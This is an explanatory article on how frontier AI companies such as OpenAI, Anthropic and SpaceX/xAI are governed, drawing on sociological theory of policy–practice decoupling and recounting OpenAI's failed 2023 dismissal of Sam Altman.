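# How companies developing advanced AI are governed, and whether their rules bind them

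## What makes the control of an AI company a safety question?

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and later merged with his rocket company, SpaceX. Each has a governance structure, which is the set of legal and internal rules that determine who directs the company, whose interests those people must serve, and who can remove them. These rules used to interest mainly investors and their lawyers. They became a subject for AI safety because people inside these companies decide whether to train a more powerful model, how long to test it, and when to release it.

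Profit and caution can conflict in an AI company's decisions. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in May 2024 that a company profits from having the best model on the market early, while its safety researchers grow more confident in a trained model the longer they can test it before launch. The company's governance structure determines who decides how much testing is enough and who can replace them. The structure may not work as written. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned to the job five days later.

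### The ordinary chain of control

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board of directors, which is legally responsible for overseeing the company. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and other executives hire the staff and run the business.

Even a shareholder with most of the votes usually has to act through the board rather than give orders to executives. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) quotes Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School, who says that the board usually decides whether to remove a chief executive, and that a controlling shareholder relies on the power to replace the board. This is why much of the argument about AI companies concerns the election of directors.

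Anthropic, in an explanation of its own governance, observes that the main mechanisms that influence directors all push them towards the financial interests of shareholders. Shareholders elect directors, can remove them, and can sue them for breach of fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and those it serves. Companies also often pay directors in shares. Customers and the general public have no right to elect, remove or sue a director. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may favour these groups anyway, a debate Anthropic leaves aside.

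Shareholders' right to sue can matter a good deal. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* recounts how an investor with nine Tesla shares challenged the $56 billion pay package that Tesla's board had awarded Musk in 2018. A judge rescinded the package in 2024 after finding that the board had lacked independence. Musk won it back on appeal in December 2025. By then Tesla had moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas and restricted such lawsuits to major shareholders.

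### Four ways to alter the chain

A nonprofit parent can control a company in place of its shareholders. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors must serve its stated mission and commonly choose their own successors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls that business. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Our structure* says the foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, through special voting rights. The foundation does not own most of the shares. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* put its stake at about 26% when OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025.

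A body that appoints directors may, however, share the power to remove them. In Not For Private Gain's *November update*, campaigners who followed the restructuring read the terms as giving the nonprofit the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors but a non-exclusive right to remove them. The nonprofit and OpenAI Group also share board members. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince had joined both boards. Where the same people sit on both, they oversee themselves, so the extra layer adds less oversight than an organisation chart would suggest.

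A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both PBCs. This form does not by itself take the election of directors away from shareholders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document filed before a company sells shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Because Anthropic's directors may lawfully weigh more than profit, a shareholder who sued them for delaying a profitable model on safety grounds would have a weaker case than at an ordinary company.

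As far as Israel knew, a member of the public who thought the directors too reckless would have no legal case. He told Time that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". In its 2026 filing, however, Anthropic describes itself as "required" to balance the interests. Both statements can be true, because directors have to do some balancing but decide how much weight to give each interest, and people outside the company cannot take them to court over the result.

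A purpose trust goes further, because it can change who chooses the directors. Most trusts exist for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can complain to a court if the trustees neglect them, but a purpose trust exists to serve an aim. Anthropic used this form for its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and gave it the same purpose as the company. The trustees have no financial stake and can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trust votes through a special class of stock with no economic rights, and Anthropic described the result as "a different kind of stockholder".

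The trustees still have to work through the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the powers in the prospectus do not include dismissing the chief executive. To remove him, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with directors who would dismiss him. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and under the original terms the trustees elect their successors. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it called it an experiment and said it was not yet ready to present it as an example for other companies.

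Share classes are the oldest and simplest of these devices. A share class is a category of shares with its own voting and economic rights, which can separate control from ownership. If a founder holds ten of a company's 100 shares and each share has one vote, the founder has 10% of the votes. If the founder's shares have ten votes each, the founder has 100 votes against 90 for everybody else, and controls the election of the board with a tenth of the equity. In general, a holder of ten-vote shares needs a little over one eleventh of all the shares to outvote the rest.

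SpaceX uses this ratio. Musk held around 94% of the ten-vote shares and roughly 85% of all votes when the company filed to go public in May 2026, according to Mint. A less common provision, in the filing excerpt that Wang and Binnie obtained, allows only holders of the ten-vote shares to remove Musk as chief executive or from the board. In most founder-led companies, the board at least keeps the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, meaning that written rules give it the power to decide this, whether or not others obey. SpaceX's board appears to lack even that, though governance experts cautioned that the full effect would depend on the company's founding documents.

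Stock exchanges normally require a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent of the company, but they exempt a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026) reported that SpaceX would claim this status, after which only its audit committee would have to consist entirely of independent directors. The exemption allows a controller to choose a board without an independent majority, but a company that has the exemption may still have such a majority. Meta is a controlled company because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, holds a majority of the votes, yet most of its directors are independent.

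Companies can combine these devices. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a purpose trust, and it has given its co-founders a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

### The externality argument

The main argument for such structures concerns externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who neither took part in it nor consented to it, such as pollution from a factory. Anthropic argues that customers, workers and suppliers can demand prices or terms that reflect what dealing with a company costs them, but the general public has no such contract and cannot charge the company for the risks it creates. The larger the externalities, the argument goes, the less one should expect a board that answers to shareholders to serve the public. Anthropic believes that the externalities of AI may be larger than any before, from national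 security risks to "fundamental threats to humanity", and that laws and social norms have not yet caught up.

Shareholders can gain from a risky release even when the expected damage to other people is larger than the profit, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company worth $100 billion can earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model three months early, with a 1% chance that the model will do $1 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 billion, five times the gain. But even if a court made the company pay until it was bankrupt, the shareholders' expected loss would be 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is half the gain.

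How much the threat of a judgment deters owners depends on the size of the company. In October 2026 KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gave Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion. Owners with that much to lose would have reason to fear a $1 trillion judgment, but only if they believed it was coming. A court would have to trace the damage to a particular model and put a price on it, and the court would have to still be working after the damage occurred. The argument for treating control as a safety question is therefore strongest for harms that are diffuse or catastrophic, and much weaker for an ordinary product failure that angers customers.

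Anthropic holds that public benefit and commercial success align in most day-to-day decisions, partly because safety research requires advanced models and the revenue to build them. It expected its Long-Term Benefit Trust to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that the company's leaders have a reason to check future models for catastrophic risks even when a rival might get to market first.

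Anthropic is an interested party, since the argument supports leaving its own leaders with a great deal of discretion. The argument also gives stronger reasons to distrust shareholders' incentives than to trust those of whoever replaces them. Trustees with no financial interest have one less motive to hurry, but they may still lack the knowledge or the nerve to stop a release.

### Directors who answer to nobody

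Critics of insulated boards argue that if shareholders cannot remove or sue the directors, and the public never could, the directors may answer to nobody. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Mint that SpaceX was "essentially closing off every possible avenue" of shareholder influence. Texas law allows the company to bar suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of its stock, and SpaceX requires arbitration, which rules out class actions. Musk himself argued for a limit in 2025, when he said he wanted enough control of Tesla to steer it, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

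Shareholders sometimes press for caution rather than speed and profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Activist shareholders had tried for years to raise the subject at annual meetings, and Meta had pushed back. Because Zuckerberg held most of the votes, they could not have passed a resolution over his opposition, so his control protected management from people who were asking for more caution.

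This objection applies most strongly to founder control, because extra votes come with no duty to use them for the public. A nonprofit board or a purpose trust at least has a stated aim that people can hold it to, and state attorneys general supervise charities. But UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic too has warned investors that the interests of the trust and the co-founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that their votes do not depend on how much of the company they own.

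Many critics would rather rely on governments than on companies' own rules. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, argued in The Economist in 2024 that self-regulation without outside oversight "will end up unenforceable", especially under the pressure of enormous profits, though they also praised private efforts to develop AI responsibly. Regulation, unlike a company's charter, also applies to its competitors. If one careful board holds back a model and a less careful company releases a similar one a month later, the board has delayed the risk to the public by only a month. Legislatures also answer to the people who bear that risk.

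This position is weak on timing. Anthropic's case depends on the law coming late, and a board has to make decisions about its current model under the law that exists at the time. Even a strict statute would rely on company staff to run the tests and report the results honestly. Regulation would take some decisions away from directors and make others reviewable, but who the directors are would still matter for safety.

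### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards and decisions, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help in building a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and tests its models against them. When a model reaches a threshold, the policy calls for particular safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model or filters on its answers. It may also call for the company to delay a release or pause training until those safeguards are in place. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind uses the name Frontier Safety Framework. Because the company writes the policy,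 interprets the test results and can amend the text, the policy's effect depends largely on who has authority over the people doing this work.

### Who elects the boards

Several of these arrangements are recent. Anthropic priced its first public share offering on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026) and announced two days later that the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) still described the nonprofit as in control of OpenAI. xAI has merged with SpaceX (Arroyo, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*, 2026), so the board that matters for xAI is now that of SpaceX, a Texas corporation (SpaceX, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Google DeepMind is likewise part of Alphabet.

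| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Latest date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit parent | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors of OpenAI Group | Appointments: June 2026, OpenAI. Nonprofit control: December 2026, EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | Listed Delaware PBC | The LTBT elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of those votes held by the co-founders' company | November 2026, Anthropic |
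| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; founders' shares carry extra votes | May 2026, Mint, on the founders' shares |
| Meta | Listed corporation | Shareholders; Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | April 2026, Dastin and colleagues |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | SpaceX's shareholders; Musk held roughly 85% of the votes before the listing | Votes: May 2026, Mint. Merger: October 2026, Arroyo |

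## Why do organisations adopt rules they do not follow?

The voting rights, trusts and safety policies of AI companies are written rules, which have no effect until people act on them. Sociologists have asked for decades why organisations keep rules that their staff ignore. They mostly studied schools, hospitals, city governments and ordinary companies, but as with the rules they found there, outsiders care that an AI company's safety policy exists and can rarely see how staff apply it.

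### Why people obey

Max Weber, the German sociologist on whose work most of this research builds, argued in the early twentieth century that people obey commands, even when nobody forces them to, because they believe the person giving the command has a right to give it. He distinguished three grounds for this belief. Under traditional authority, people obey a king because custom gives him the throne. Under charismatic authority, they obey a leader because they believe in the leader's extraordinary gifts. Under legal-rational authority, they obey whoever holds an office, within the limits of written rules.

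Companies officially run on legal-rational authority, which OpenAI's directors relied on when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees may also follow a founder because they believe in him personally, which is closer to charismatic authority. If the board and the founder disagree, the board keeps its formal authority but may find that few people will carry out its decision.

Weber linked the rise of bureaucracy to expanding markets and centralised states, which both had complicated work to coordinate. Later theorists concluded that organisations with formal rules succeed because the rules coordinate the work. By the 1970s, research inside organisations had made this hard to believe. Staff often broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to coordinate much. If rules did not coordinate the work, it was unclear why organisations kept writing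 more of them.

### Rules that win support

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that an organisation's formal structure can be useful even if it does not direct the work. By formal structure they meant the offices, departments and programmes on the organisation chart, and the goals and policies that connect them. A structure that matches what society expects of a proper organisation brings legitimacy, which is an audience's belief that an organisation or its decisions are proper and deserve support. Legitimacy brings loans, donations, investment and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structure improves the work.

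Meyer and Rowan's simplest example is the No Smoking sign. A building's owner needs the sign, whether or not anyone enforces it, to avoid a charge of negligence and, in extreme cases, to stop the state from closing the building. Economic forecasts can work the same way. Even if nobody reads or believes a forecast, it reassures investors, and if a plan fails, the managers can point to the forecast as proof that they were prudent. Meyer and Rowan called such widely accepted rules "myths", meaning that people take their value for granted without checking what they achieve, not that the rules are useless.

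Some organisations depend on this kind of support more than others. Customers and governments can inspect a car and reject a bad one, so a car maker has to organise its work around making cars that run. It is much harder to show that a school has produced a defective graduate. People therefore judge a school by whether its teachers are certified and its curriculum is approved, and the school can keep their confidence without evidence of how much its pupils learn.

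An AI company resembles the car maker in its product and the school in its safety work. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes working code, but cannot find out whether the company's tests would have caught a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The theory therefore predicts that outsiders will judge the product by its performance and the safety work by outward forms such as a published policy, a committee or a report. Meyer and Rowan thought an organisation's place on this scale could change, because what counts as a measurable result depends partly on what organisations and their audiences agree to measure. Better tests of dangerous capabilities would let outsiders judge safety work more by its results.

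### How the gap opens

Some of the rules an organisation adopts to satisfy outsiders soon get in the way of its work. The rules are general and do not fit every particular case. Different audiences also demand different things, so the organisation ends up with rules that contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan considered four responses and found a flaw in each. An organisation that refuses to adopt the rules loses support. One that follows them rigidly and cuts itself off from outside dealings soon disappoints the people who depend on it. One that openly admits the rules do not suit its work destroys the legitimacy they brought. One that promises reform concedes that its present structure is inadequate.

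Organisations more often keep the rules but let the work depart from them, which is called policy–practice decoupling. This can happen without anyone ordering it. Managers delegate the work to professionals without supervising them closely. They state goals in terms of activity, so a hospital promises to treat patients, not to cure them. They avoid collecting figures that would show how well the work is going, and they turn inspection into a formality. Staff sort out the remaining conflicts among themselves and value colleagues who can get things done despite the rules.

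The arrangement lasts because everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan argued that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent", since people who believe in an organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make it function. But it also discourages inspections, because they imply that somebody may not be doing their job. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, government departments and boards of trustees also tend to accept an organisation's credentials and stated goals at face value, which takes less effort than checking them.

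This last observation may be the most important part of the theory for AI companies. Nonprofit directors and trustees who can replace a company's leadership, like those described in the previous section, can still fail to ask how the safety tests went. But Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and illustrations without testing them. They also took no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good.

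### Why companies copy one another's rules

If organisations adopt rules to look proper, something must determine what looks proper in their field. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) observed that organisations in an established field become more alike in structure, even though each makes its own reasonable decisions about how to cope with uncertainty. They called this process isomorphism and attributed it to coercion, imitation and professional norms.

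Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, above all the state. Mimetic pressure, or imitation, arises when managers who do not know what works copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training carry the same idea of good practice from one employer to the next.

Several pressures can act on one organisation at once. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells the case of WNET, New York's public television station, which DiMaggio and Powell had watched struggling with budget cuts under the Reagan administration. WNET depended on government money and could not risk upsetting its critics in Washington. It also hired consultants, who were spreading a few standard models of organisation around the country. The station had consisted of many small, autonomous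 departments. The consultants recommended a more top-down structure to make it look modern, and the station ended up resembling other broadcasters.

The frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also resemble one another, and any of the three routes could produce this. A law might require such a policy, a company unsure how to manage the risk might copy a rival's, or staff who move between laboratories might bring the same ideas with them. *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory* (Scott, 1987) names the state and professional bodies as the two main forces that shape what organisations in a field treat as proper. Where the state requires little and a profession is still forming, imitation is likely to account for more of the resemblance.

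Similarity between companies' rules does not alone show that the rules are empty. Companies also copy practices that work, and engineers facing the same problem may independently reach the same solution. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at who adopts a rule and when.

In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied civil service reform in 167 American cities from 1880 to 1935. The reform replaced political patronage with examinations and fixed procedures for hiring city employees. If cities adopted it to solve a problem, the cities with that problem should have adopted it first, and a city's characteristics, such as its size or the make-up of its population, should predict adoption.

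Cities' characteristics predicted which of them adopted the reform early. As the reform spread, cities adopted it whether or not they shared those characteristics. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the reform had by then become part of what a proper city government was expected to have. Where state law required the reform, cities adopted it much faster, and their characteristics mattered less from the start.

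The study supports the idea that the reasons for adopting a rule change as the rule becomes normal, but it measured only whether cities adopted the reform. A city that had adopted examinations could presumably still have hired the mayor's friends. Late adopters may also have had a practical reason that the data would miss, such as other cities having already worked out how to run the examinations cheaply. Among AI companies, the first to write a safety policy may have had a particular problem in mind. The tenth company's policy is weaker evidence that the company has thought about its own risks, because by then not having a policy would look negligent.

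### Legitimate in whose eyes?

Both theories treat legitimacy as something an organisation gains from its surroundings as a whole, but investors, employees, regulators and the public want different things. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy by the basis for an audience's approval. Pragmatic legitimacy is based on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its judgement that the organisation is doing the right thing, and cognitive legitimacy on the organisation making sense to people, to the point where they take it for granted.

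An investor who accepts Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust because it has not hurt the company's growth gives the trust pragmatic legitimacy. A safety researcher who approves of it because people with no financial stake should oversee a dangerous technology gives it moral legitimacy. A board of directors has cognitive legitimacy because most people can hardly imagine a company without one, so they never ask whether a company should have one.

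New arrangements start without this last kind of support. Meyer and Rowan had observed that organisations with unique structures lack an accepted way to account for themselves, so they are more exposed to accusations of negligence or irrationality. Describing a new arrangement in familiar terms may help, as Anthropic did when it called the trust a kind of stockholder.

One decision can also raise a company's standing with one audience and lower it with another. Suppose a board delays a profitable model for three months of extra tests. Outside safety researchers may approve on moral grounds. But employees who hold shares and customers who were waiting for the model may withdraw support on pragmatic grounds, and they have more ways to hurt the company than the researchers do. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a board is "legitimate" unless they know who thinks so and why. Legitimacy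 is also not a measure of risk, since an audience can approve of a safety process that does not work.

Suchman also described a division among researchers who study legitimacy. Some treat it as something managers pursue deliberately, by choosing symbols that win support. Others think cultural pressures across a whole sector shape what managers can imagine doing in the first place. If managers chose a particular safety policy to win support, its gaps may be intentional. If they were instead following the sector's culture, they may sincerely believe that the policy is what responsible companies do.

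### Announced and not carried out

James Westphal and Edward Zajac's *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) examines share buy-back programmes, in which a company announces that it will use spare cash to buy its own shares. Investors tend to welcome the news as a sign that managers will return money to them rather than spend it on projects of their own. The announcement does not usually oblige the company to buy anything, so a company could win investors' approval and never buy a share, although outsiders could later check whether it had.

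Westphal and Zajac compared the share buyback programmes that large American companies announced with the shares they went on to buy. Companies were more likely to fail to follow through if their chief executive had more power over the board, if they had ties to other companies that had done the same, or if they had previously adopted some other policy without carrying it out. Executives had apparently learned, from their own experience or from their contacts, that they could announce a policy without implementing it.

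Meyer and Rowan attributed decoupling to rules that do not suit the work. Westphal and Zajac tied it more directly to the control of companies, finding that it also depends on whether anyone has the power to make a company do what it has promised. Their finding is a correlation, and powerful chief executives may differ from others in ways that the study did not capture. A buy-back is far easier to audit than a safety test, because the number of shares a company has bought is a matter of record. If companies fail to carry out even the buy-backs they announce, there is little reason to expect them to keep safety promises that outsiders cannot check.

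Some gaps between rules and practice, however, are unintentional. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that companies under identical pressures differed in how and why their practices departed from their policies. Where managers knew much more than outsiders did, the gap was intentional and depended on how managers saw their own interests. Where outsiders made competing demands, the gap was unplanned, as managers in different parts of the company read the situation differently. An executive at a chemicals company told the researchers that "we can't manage everything from the center".

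An AI company meets both conditions, because it knows far more about its unreleased models than outsiders do, and its customers want faster releases while its critics want slower ones. A missed safety test could therefore be deliberate, or it could have happened because two teams each believed the other had done it. More disclosure would make it harder to fake compliance, but Crilly and colleagues trace unplanned non-compliance to a lack of agreement among managers, which disclosure to outsiders would not fix by itself.

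### Rules that work on paper and in practice but not in effect

By the 2010s, auditors, rating agencies and the public were increasingly asking organisations for evidence that they did what their policies promised, and neglect of a rule became harder to hide. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that this pressure had made means–ends decoupling more common and more consequential. In means–ends decoupling, an organisation follows a rule, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose.

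Staff training illustrates the difference. If a company requires every employee to take a data security course and half never do, its practice does not match its policy. If they all take the course but still open malicious emails as often as before, the company has complied fully and its data are no safer.

Bromley and Powell expected three consequences when it is hard to tell whether the means serve the end. The organisation's internal structure becomes more complicated as it adds people and procedures to monitor the activity. The organisation is always reforming itself. And the monitoring takes resources away from the goal it was supposed to serve. In an AI company, a sign of this would be safety staff who spend their time documenting tests instead of devising better ones. The claim that this form is now the more common one comes from a review of existing research, and nobody has counted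 all the cases.

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, objected to using the word "decoupling" for both policy–practice and means–ends gaps. Policy–practice decoupling concerns how an audience comes to regard an organisation as proper, and the gap becomes a scandal once that audience starts to check. Means–ends decoupling is a technical failure, in which the organisation's chosen method does not work. Whatever they are called, the two problems need different remedies. A stricter inspector can make a company run its safety test, but if the test misses the danger, somebody has to invent a better one.

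Frank Wijen argued in 2014 that strictly enforcing environmental and social standards can limit how far they achieve their goals. The same could happen with AI. If a regulator punishes every departure from a fixed list of tests, a company has good reason to run exactly those tests, including outdated ones, and little reason to try a new one that might reveal a problem. Haack and Schoeneborn replied that Wijen's trade-off was too static, because rules and goals change as people argue about them.

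### When insiders take the rules seriously

Tolbert and Zucker raised a central puzzle about decoupling in a 1996 essay. If everybody knows that a rule has no effect on behaviour, it is hard to see how the rule can still impress anyone. One possible answer is that the gap between rule and practice is often temporary. It may end with the rule falling into disrepute or with people starting to obey it.

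András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) examined a government agency in a post-communist country that came to follow formal rules it had first adopted largely for show. As the agency's staff changed, newer officials who believed in the rules began to apply them. An organisation that adopts a policy for appearance's sake often has to hire people to administer it, and the people who apply for such jobs tend to think the policy matters.

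Public promises can have a similar effect on managers. Haack and Schoeneborn describe research on companies that were suspected of neglecting their social or environmental policies and responded by committing to them more loudly. Their managers then became "morally entrapped" because they knew they had given critics and employees a standard to hold them to. Even an insincere promise can therefore be useful if someone remembers it and has the standing to bring it up.

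Staff who believe in a company's rules may not have enough power to make it follow them. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) found from interviews with 26 ethics staff in AI companies that they could establish new procedures but had little authority over the products.

### One rule and three ways for it to fail

An AI company might adopt the rule "no release before the safety evaluation is approved", where the evaluation tests for dangerous capabilities and the policy names the person or committee who approves it. The company can break this rule, follow it with an evaluation that cannot detect the hazard, or rewrite it before it would block a release. Any safety rule can be checked for these three possibilities, each of which leaves different evidence.

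| What the company does | What an outsider would observe | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | A release with no evaluation report, or an approval that bears a later date than the release. If the company publishes no dates, nothing unusual | Internal records, or testimony from staff |
| Follows the rule with an evaluation that cannot detect the hazard | A report, an approval and a release, in the right order | The test methods and their error rates; outside testers who find what the company missed; an accident |
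| Rewrites the rule before it binds | Each release complies with the policy in force that day, but an earlier version would have stopped one | Dated copies of every version, and the date on which the company learned the test result |

A broken rule is the easiest failure to define, but companies can dispute whether they have broken one. "Release" might mean a launch to the public, a preview for a few customers or use by the company's own staff. "Approved" might include approval on condition that the remaining tests are finished later. An outsider should therefore establish what the words meant before the dispute began. A missing report suggests that a company skipped its tests but doesn't prove it, since the company may have done them without publishing the results. That would break any promise to publish, but not a rule requiring tests before release.

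An ineffective evaluation is harder to spot, because from outside it looks the same as a successful one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives dangerous help in one out of every 1,000 attempts to obtain it, and that evaluators make 100 independent attempts. The chance that they see nothing is 0.999^100, or about 90%. They would need roughly 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. If users make a million such attempts after release, the model will give dangerous help about 1,000 times. Everyone in this example has obeyed the rule, and the person who signed the approval may have acted in good faith.

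More attempts would not help if the test is the wrong kind, such as one that asks the model plain questions when a determined attacker would give it tools and days to work. An outsider can ask whether the evaluators have tried their test on a model they know has the dangerous capability. If the test misses the capability there, a clean result on another model is very weak evidence that the model lacks it. An outsider can also ask whether the evaluation has ever delayed a release. If a company has never failed its own test, its models may be safe or the test may be weak, and nobody can tell which from the record of approvals. A delay that visibly cost the company money is better evidence that the rule binds it.

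A rewritten rule does not fit neatly into either kind of decoupling. On the day of release, the company's practice matches its policy, and its evaluation may be a good one, but the rule no longer constrains the company. Suppose that the policy requires approval from an independent committee, the committee is about to refuse, and the company amends the policy so that the chief executive can approve the release instead. An outsider who reads only the current policy will find perfect compliance. To detect the change, they would have to compare it with the earlier version, which they may be unable to do if nobody has kept a copy.

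Companies also have good reasons to rewrite safety rules. The first thresholds in a new field are partly guesswork, and a rule that blocks harmless models but lets dangerous ones through ought to change. An honest correction and an evasion can be worded the same way, but the circumstances help to tell them apart. It matters whether the change loosened or tightened the rule, whether the company already knew the test results, whether the change applied to a model already being tested, and whether the people who approved it stood to gain from the release. A company that loosened a rule a year before any model came near the threshold, and published its reasons, has a much better case than one that loosened it in the week of a launch.

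## Why did the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive fail in 2023?

Sam Altman got his job back in November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed him, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. No court had overruled them, and the rules that let them dismiss him had not changed.

The dismissal is unusually well documented for a boardroom dispute. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company, and the case made private messages public and put most of the main participants under oath. A jury ruled against Musk in May 2026. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, cautions that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

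### A board with no duty to its investors

In 2019, OpenAI added a business under the nonprofit's control to raise money. It was a "capped-profit" company, which limited how much investors could earn. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* gives Microsoft's limit as 100 times its initial investment of $1 billion. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in a 2019 email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining".

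When OpenAI announced the new company in 2019, it said the company's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, the nonprofit's statement of principles. All investors and employees signed agreements to that effect. The agreement governing Aestas, LLC (2023), a vehicle for OpenAI's investors, opened with a warning that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one.

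Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023 but had no seat on its board. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's contract let it block "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change in OpenAI's structure. None of GeekWire's examples concerns the choice of chief executive.

Six people sat on the nonprofit's board. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. If Sutskever sided with the independent directors, they had four of the six votes.

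### The directors' case against Altman

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, shows that he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Several directors then left for unrelated reasons. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used a disappearing email, and he did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

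The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever testified that most or perhaps all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. One section concerned the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted under questioning that he did not know whether the model had gone through it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

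Musk's lawyers went further at the trial, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely told others that it needed none. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that their governance expert, David Schizer, said no board could accept such conduct. But Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, assumed the lawyers would prove their claims, so his testimony does not confirm them.

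Toner and McCauley gave broader reasons for dismissing Altman. In testimony quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026), Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman told different people opposite things. Altman, however, told the jury that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

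The two sides largely agree about what happened when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Toner and McCauley learned of the launch from Twitter, and Altman acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the board about it. But he described the launch as a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. McCauley found it extremely concerning that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge.

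### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November the four directors told Murati that she would become interim chief executive the next day. They told Altman of his dismissal at noon on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes after she had called Microsoft. In a public statement that OpenAI (2023) published immediately, the board accused him of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It referred to a "deliberative review process" but gave no example of anything he had said or concealed. The board also announced that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job, and predicted a "seamless transition".

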